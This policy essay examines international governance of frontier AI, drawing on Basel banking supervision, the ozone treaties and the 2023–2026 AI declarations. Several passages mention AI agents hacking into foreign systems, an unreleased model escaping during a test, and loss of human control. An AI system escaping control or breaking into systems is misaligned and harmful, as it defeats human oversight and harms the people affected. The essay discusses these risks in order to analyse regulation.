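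After a meeting on 1 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) said that frontier models may sharply increase cyber risks and that rushed software repairs could add to them, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). On 31 August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the summary of his letter, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole financial system. Bailey wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

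Bailey's letter went beyond banks. He wrote that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. He asked governments to support safe and responsible release "as a priority" (FSB press release, 2026).

His requests to banks were more concrete. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reported that he asked them to prepare for attacks that disable several firms or a shared supplier at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reported that he also asked them to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines with no software installed.

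The FSB's detailed guidance, a set of 12 sound practices finalized in October, helps banks govern their own use of AI, from development to deployment. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation of the draft, states that the practices are not an international standard. The FSB did not develop them for the risks of frontier models, although some would help a bank respond to such risks, according to Orrick (2026). In November the FSB listed AI among its priorities for 2027, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reported.

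The FSB can therefore do little about developers. Its members supervise banks, and in the press release it commits only to considering steps "within its mandate and expertise". But its warning carries some weight because it comes from officials with no AI industry to promote, and because American and Chinese authorities already sit together on the board. The two governments could use the board as a first place to exchange reports of AI-driven attacks on banks.

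### Where the comparison breaks down

AI safety has no equivalent of bank capital. Accountants can check a bank's capital because its assets must equal its debts plus the owners' money, so a false entry causes a mismatch elsewhere. No such accounts exist for a model's dangerous abilities, and the tests needed in their place are immature. Mehta adds that lenders constantly reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for an AI developer. Even with accounts and markets, 32 banks gave different estimates of the risk of the same loans.

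Calling Mehta's precautions "buffers" also overstates the protection they offer. A bank's capital absorbs losses. If the bank with €4.8 billion of capital loses €3 billion, its owners bear the loss and its depositors keep their money. If many banks get into trouble together, a central bank can lend to them. Mehta's buffers, such as more testing or better isolation, make a catastrophe less likely but absorb none of the damage. He acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a central bank rescue.

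Mehta himself gives the harshest version of this criticism, that ratios and tiers might look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking, and so falsely reassure people. He replies that pilot exercises would test the measures and could prove them wrong. Exercises can show how quickly a working group reacts to a stolen model, but not how often a model with a robustness score of 0.9 will cause a disaster, because nobody can collect data from enough disasters to estimate that rate.

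Bank regulators learned from real failures. Herstatt's collapse led to the Basel Committee, BCCI's to the rule on home supervision, and the 2008 crisis to Basel III. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2008 crisis, but the world recovered and regulators could study what went wrong. Regulators may be able to learn from AI hacking in a similar way, because the break-ins of 2026 did limited damage and left detailed logs. An engineered pandemic or a loss of human control may not leave anyone able to write the improved standard.

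AI also changes faster than the Basel process moved. Nine years passed between Congress's instruction in 1983 and the Basel I deadline. Developers now replace their best models several times a year, so a standard that took that long would describe technology nobody uses any more.

The politics of Basel may be the hardest part to copy. China joined the committee in March 2009, after Basel I and Basel II were in place. It then helped to write Basel III and earned a top grade for adopting it, so a rival can accept a framework it did not create. But China joined after others had set the committee's practices, and at a time when its banks wanted to expand abroad. In AI, China already hosts some of the leading developers. The United States cannot settle the terms with Britain and expect China to follow, as Japan did in 1987, and the threat of losing American customers is weaker against developers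 that can rely on Chinese ones.

### What governments could still borrow

Even without an AI equivalent of the capital ratio, governments could copy the Basel Committee's structure. A standing AI committee with its own staff could begin with questions that need no new science, such as which incidents governments must report to each other, how fast, and who supervises which company. The Basel Committee spent its early years largely on who supervises whom. The network of AI safety institutes could grow into such a body, but its members mostly test models, and few can write or enforce rules. An effective committee would need regulators as members, including Chinese ones.

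Peer review would also transfer well. Reviewers could grade whether a country's law covers internal use, gives inspectors access to developers, requires protection against theft of parameters, and obliges the government to warn foreign victims. They would read statutes and interview officials, and would rarely need secret test results. The grades would measure a government's legal powers but give little information about whether a particular model is safe. They would probably not persuade a government to change its law if its own AI industry opposed the change, as the EU's derivatives exemption suggests.

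Home–host supervision could do more for bystanders than any import rule. If country A had to supervise all of Kestrel's developer, as a home regulator supervises a whole bank, its duty would cover foreign offices, test environments and models that never go on sale. For the biggest international banks, home and host supervisors meet regularly in groups called colleges. A college for Kestrel's developer would have given a country like Australia a named official to call and a right to hear about a breach, instead of an email to a public inbox twelve weeks later.

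AI would need a wider definition of a host, however. A bank's host is a country where the bank does business, but an AI agent can enter a government's computers in a country where its developer has no customers. The home country also has to be willing and able to repair the damage. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in 2008, Iceland protected savers at home, and the British and Dutch governments had to compensate their own citizens who held the bank's online accounts. After an AI incident, a developer's home government could likewise repair its own hospitals before helping other countries.

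Finally, governments could adapt the surcharge for the largest banks. Basel III requires these banks to hold extra capital worth between 1% and 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, depending on their size, complexity and links to other banks. The FSB published its latest list of them on 25 November 2026. The most important AI developers could instead face extra duties, such as permanent outside evaluators, stronger defences against spies and a rehearsed plan for shutting a model down. The American state laws already have such a tier, but base it on revenue.

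Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since thieves may target a small company with a very capable model and weak security. The tier would also have to depend on capability and reach, measured in a way that developers cannot temporarily lower. Some banks shrink their business in the last weeks of the year to land in a lower surcharge bracket, and a developer could as easily disconnect its best model on the day of the assessment. Regulators could avoid this by assessing the most capable model that a company ran at any time in the past year, including unreleased models.

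## Whether convergence leads to binding obligations or displaces them

Peer review, common incident-reporting deadlines and supervisory colleges would not require any government to limit what its own developers do. Some people expect this kind of regulatory convergence to lead to binding limits, while others expect governments to settle for it instead. Both expectations depend on several premises, any of which could be false.

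### The argument that soft rules harden

The optimistic case has four steps:

1. Governments that already share definitions, tests and reporting forms have less to negotiate when they write a treaty.
2. Officials who test models together learn which partners are competent and whom to call.
3. Once a country's own law requires a precaution, promising other countries to keep it costs little. Companies that already pay for the precaution want their foreign rivals to pay for it too.
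4. When an accident makes voters demand action, governments can therefore agree quickly on a text that is nearly finished.

The standard theory, from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), rates agreements on obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how exactly the rules define the required conduct) and delegation (whether the parties let an outside body, such as a court, interpret and apply the rules). Hard law rates high on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. The Basel capital ratio, for instance, is precise but not binding.

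Soft agreements are quicker to negotiate and restrict governments' independence less. They also let governments see how a rule works before committing to it. Abbott and Snidal think a soft agreement can be a stage on the way to a hard one but is often a sensible place to stop, so their theory doesn't predict that a given declaration will become a treaty.

For frontier AI, the first step is the weakest. Allied institutes share work on how to test models, but the hardest part of a treaty between rivals would be verifying how each side uses its chips. A shared test of models' hacking ability, for example, would not help an inspector find an undeclared data centre.

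### The argument that soft rules displace hard ones

The pessimistic case also has four steps:

1. Few officials understand frontier AI, and leaders give it only a few days a year, so work on one agreement takes time from another.
2. Governments finish the easy agreement first and tell the public that they have dealt with the problem.
3. When a parliament proposes something stricter, companies reply that they already meet the international standard. A rule that its authors meant as a minimum becomes a maximum.
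4. Governments that had no part in writing the rules see them as a rival club's project and are harder to bring in later.

Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that soft and hard rules support each other when powerful states broadly share an aim, but that states can use soft rules to weaken hard ones when they disagree about who should bear the costs. The United States and China disagree about a good deal, so they could use soft rules on AI in the same way.

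The first step is doubtful after a scandal, because attention grows. After the break-ins of mid-2026, governments and companies signed three texts on frontier AI in seven weeks.

A weak agreement can be worth having even if it makes a treaty less likely. In the earlier example, ten developers with a yearly risk of 1% each created a total risk of 9.6%. Suppose a voluntary declaration would persuade one of them to halve its risk, lowering the total to 9.1%, while a treaty would make all ten do so, lowering it to 4.9%. If a treaty has a 20% chance without the declaration, the expected risk is 8.6%. If the declaration leaves that chance unchanged, the expected risk falls to 8.3%. The declaration increases the expected risk only if it cuts the chance of a treaty from 20% to below about 11%. If it instead raises the chance to 30%, the expected risk falls to 7.8%.

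### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. CFCs put bystanders at risk, since gas from a spray can in Ohio could thin the ozone over a country that had banned spray cans.

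Governments met in Vienna in March 1985 but could not agree on limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC spray cans, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity, and its factories had plenty unused. The convention they signed committed them to do research and exchange data, but not to cut CFCs. They also passed a resolution asking the UN's environment programme to convene talks on a CFC protocol, with a conference in 1987 if possible.

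Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC maker, endorsed international limits. It expected American law to tighten anyway, and it was well placed to sell substitutes. On 16 September 1987, two and a half years after Vienna, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years.

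The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members would stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting to them, and finally stop importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. These restrictions make joining more attractive as membership grows. Suppose an outsider saves $20 million a year by ignoring the cuts and loses $5 million for each member that closes its market. With three members it loses $15 million and stays out, but with five it loses $25 million and is better off joining. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to act alone.

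At meetings in 1990 and 1992, members replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out, which rich countries had to complete by 1996. A two-thirds majority could speed up the existing cuts for everyone without another round of ratification. Every UN member state has since joined.

The Montreal Protocol has a provision similar to Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods made with uncertified AI. It required members to consider banning products that non-members had made with CFCs but that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 the members decided that a ban was not feasible. A customs laboratory can detect CFCs in a refrigerator's pipes but can't determine which solvent a factory used months earlier.

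The Vienna Convention helped bring about the Montreal Protocol by giving negotiators a forum, shared data and a target year, and no government managed to use it as an excuse to stop there. But the Antarctic ozone findings and DuPont's change of position might have produced a protocol without it. The convention was also a binding treaty, though an imprecise one, whereas declarations on AI have been neither binding nor precise.

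### Autonomous weapons and forests

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2014 its members began talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In 2019 they adopted 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

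No treaty followed. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still asking for negotiations to begin that November. This account comes from a news item that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that co-sponsored the forum, published alongside Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

The members decide by consensus, so a single opponent can block negotiations. Russia, India and the United States have all opposed a new treaty at various times. The members have not agreed on which weapons a ban would cover. Armies develop these weapons for their own use, so the threat of a closed market would not influence them.

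There is some evidence that convergence displaces binding obligations. In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed. The United States preferred such non-binding measures to a treaty. But it had opposed a treaty years before it wrote the declaration, which suggests that its opposition led to the declaration.

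Forests offer a clearer case. At the Rio summit of 1992, governments that wanted a forest treaty settled for a statement of principles, whose official title includes the words "non-legally binding". In 2000 they created the UN Forum on Forests to continue the discussion. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who studied the negotiations, argued that governments deliberately denied the forum policy-making power so that they could appear to act without having to. As of 2026, there is still no general forest treaty.

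### Why ozone went further

| Condition | Ozone, 1985–87 | Autonomous weapons, since 2014 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the leading producers | The United States pushed for cuts | Several major military powers oppose a treaty | The United States rejects global rules; China favours a global body but has accepted no limits |
| Cost of acting | Small, with substitutes in sight | Loss of a military advantage | Loss of commercial and military advantage |
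| Pressure on outsiders | Trade limits on goods that customs can test | None | Control over chips and market access, but no way to test how a company made its goods |
| Way of tightening the rules | Two-thirds vote | Consensus | No body exists |

The most important condition was probably the position of the leading producers. American officials estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country complied. The United States therefore had good reason to act alone, and the treaty mainly got other countries to make cuts too. The government has no such reason in the earlier example, where a precaution costs $10 billion and saves $5 billion at home.

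American leaders would act alone on AI if they believed that an accident would mostly hurt Americans and that preventing one would require little sacrifice. The first belief is plausible if the accident is a loss of control over AI. They reject the second because they think delay would give China the lead.

### Five declarations on frontier AI

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments and companies signed five notable declarations or sets of commitments on frontier AI. None is legally binding.

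| Text | Who signed | What they promised | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To identify shared risks, study them together and develop national policies | Russia and most smaller countries |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; separately, 16 companies | Governments: to work out thresholds for severe risk. Companies: to publish safety frameworks and stop if they cannot control a risk | China, which attended the talks |
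| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission | Nothing of their own; they call for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and work toward an international institution | At launch: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Four layers of controls and audits inside each company | Every other government, and Microsoft |
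| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Common evaluation methods, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

Only the Bletchley Declaration was signed by both leading AI powers, the US and China. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley declaration* (2023) called the Chinese vice-minister's presence a first for Western efforts on AI safety. All 28 governments at the summit signed, along with the EU, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*.

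At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to create the network of safety institutes that later ran the joint tests. According to the UK government, they said the network would share information about models and monitor safety incidents. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* found that the ministers' statement on risk thresholds lacked specificity. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and Zhipu (the Chinese developer now called Z.ai), made a stronger promise. Each would decide for itself which risks were intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

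Later summits moved away from safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The 2026 New Delhi summit ended with a text that stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk considered close to the Trump administration's position.

### The Call for Control

The incidents of mid-2026 brought attention back to safety. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) just before the UN's annual gathering of leaders. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the large countries that had not signed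 at launch.

The signatories want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no testing regime.

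Most of these countries use foreign frontier models and host no leading developer. In the ozone talks, the largest producer was among those demanding limits.

### The White House accord

Eight days later President Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The signatories agreed that each company should have:

- internal controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking;
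- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's controls would apply before a model goes on sale. Its signatories include all four developers whose agents, according to the European Commission, had caused incidents. If each company honoured the accord, it would address the testing failures that the EU's rules may not cover.

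However, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire by a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments, explains why the wording obliges nobody. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only when they say they will meet regularly to set standards. By contrast, the committee's own agreements with companies have to be effective, verifiable and enforceable by law. The former official also finds the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

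Mondaq notes that the accord does not define an independent auditor, set out what the audit must test, or require companies to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly firm, keep the report private and still claim to comply.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The accord may be enforceable without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could act against a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The institute, which generally opposes regulation, sees this as an advantage because companies can still choose the method.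 The agency would still have to prove that a vague promise misled someone.

### The Paris declaration

French president Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. Official lists of who signed the Paris declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatories, so these numbers may be out of date. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control are on the Dutch list.

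The wording also differs. The French text (the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) and the Dutch text call for urgent results on "verification", but the Canadian text omits the word. The signatories did not say how verification would work.

The signatories' promises address the dangers more directly than the promises made at Bletchley. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Governments and companies promise to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, set up a shared repository, and develop rapid alerts for serious incidents and precursors of harm. Governments also acknowledge that their laws should settle who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses a border.

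Qualifications weaken the commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with existing practices. On incident reporting, signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help". Australia is not a signatory, and a developer whose agent entered an Australian website could take twelve weeks to report it without clearly breaking its commitments.

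Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Treasury Secretary Bessent took part although the United States did not sign, and that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, the French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

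### What three years of declarations show

The declarations partly support the argument that convergence leads to binding obligations. The network that governments launched at Seoul ran joint tests, and the Paris signatories now count on it to make results comparable across countries. Attention has also moved from general research to shutdown mechanisms, internal use and alerts.

The best evidence that voluntary commitments become binding comes from domestic law. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to do so and to follow them. But California's legislators might have acted without the summit, since several companies had already published frameworks before it. Only part of the promise became binding, because the law requires a framework but lets each company set its own thresholds.

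More than three years have passed since the Bletchley summit, longer than it took to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. No binding international limit exists, and fewer of the countries that matter most take part. China did not sign at Seoul, and the United States has signed neither of the two international texts of 2026. Google and Meta accepted the Seoul commitments but have not signed the Paris declaration.

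This does not prove that the declarations displaced a treaty. They could have done so only if a treaty had been likely without them, and no leading AI power was close to accepting one. The American government opposes global rules for its own reasons, and a weaker or stronger text in Paris would hardly have changed its position.

Displacement is a more plausible risk inside the United States, where some members of Congress have proposed binding rules. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. If Congress drops its proposals because the companies have already promised audits, the accord will have displaced binding rules, as the pessimists fear.

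### Anthropic's pause pledge

In a policy first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. It removed this pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

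The episode is a strong test of voluntary commitments because Anthropic had built its reputation on safety. Its original pledge applied regardless of what others did, but the new condition makes a pause depend on its competitors, a problem states also faced with missiles.

Existing rules did not prevent the change. California's law had been in force for almost eight weeks, but it lets a developer amend its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic had also promised, in the Seoul commitments, not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control. Its new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, but no institution could enforce the promise.

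The change gives the building-up argument some support, because a company that cannot realistically stop alone has a reason to want rules for everyone. It does not show that Anthropic became indifferent to risk. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with evaluation systems to monitor progress worldwide, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. The ban would not restore the pause, but it would cover one danger that he thinks companies should not have to manage alone.

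### Civilian regulation first

Several groups want countries to regulate their own developers before they negotiate a treaty, though for different reasons. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the United States is well placed to help shape global governance. The federal government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no company can match. A federal law would give other countries a model, much as American banking rules preceded the first Basel accord.

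Some of OpenAI's critics also favour national action, but they want much stricter rules. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organization, said a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with heavy fines and prison sentences for executives, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Aguirre wants every country to license models before development and again before release, stop work on AI that improves itself, and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

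National law is the fastest route to binding rules, and a treaty would need it anyway, because governments can only promise what they can enforce. But the laws of the United States and China matter most. If neither country passes strict rules, other countries will have only the limited leverage of access to their own markets.

### A treaty now

Advocates of an immediate treaty doubt that national rules can survive international competition. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. It proposed a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The group left the details to governments.

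None of the texts signed by November 2026 contains such limits, and the deadline will almost certainly pass without them. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because campaigners often choose early deadlines to create pressure.

A framework convention is a more gradual version, in which governments sign a general treaty and add binding protocols later, as they did for ozone. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues for one on the ground that some AI risks cross borders, so governments may be unable to protect their own citizens alone. A convention would improve on the recent declarations if it set a date for the first protocol, as the Vienna resolution did. It could also end up like the Forum on Forests if governments agreed to it because they expected to add no protocols.

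### No global rules

The Trump administration opposes international rules for AI. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control it. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to stop AI development or restrict it with new global governance structures, according to reporter.gr. Kratsios has also said he prefers to regulate sector by sector, with officials who know medicine or aviation handling AI in their own fields.

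The argument has some force. International bodies are slow, frontier AI changes quickly, and a government that cannot verify a rival's compliance may restrain only itself. The United States can also deal with China directly, and the two have opened a dialogue on AI incidents.

But sector regulators are poorly suited to catastrophic risks. No aviation or medicine regulator is responsible for an unreleased model that escapes during a hacking test. The administration's position also leaves out the countries that such a model could harm. Australia is not part of the White House meetings or the US–China dialogue, and the accord gives it no right to a warning.

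### What would settle the question by the end of 2028

Events in the next two years could favour either argument.

| Subject | Would favour building up | Would favour displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Paris incident alerts | Signatories pass laws with deadlines for warning foreign victims | A signatory drops such a law and cites the declaration as sufficient |
| White House accord | Congress turns the four layers into law, or the trade commission punishes a company that skips its audit | Congress overrides the stricter state laws and leaves only the accord |
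| Institution proposed in the Call for Control | UN members open negotiations with a target date and use the network's test methods | Members keep exploring the idea and argue that the network already does the job |
| Membership | The United States or China joins a text that others wrote | Rival groups adopt incompatible tests and refuse each other's results |
| Developers | Signatories lobby for binding rules on their competitors | Signatories use the declarations to argue against stricter rules |

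Evidence on the second row may come first. The New York and Illinois laws take effect during this period, so Congress has a reason to decide soon whether a federal rule should replace them.

A serious incident would most directly test the argument that soft cooperation builds toward binding obligations. The cooperation would have helped if governments then agreed within months on binding terms that reused the Paris reporting format and the network's tests, but it would have achieved little if they had to start by arguing over what counts as an incident.

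Evidence of displacement would be a specific draft law or treaty that a government abandons because a voluntary text already covers the subject. The absence of a binding rule by the end of 2028 would not be enough, because a lack of political will would produce the same result.
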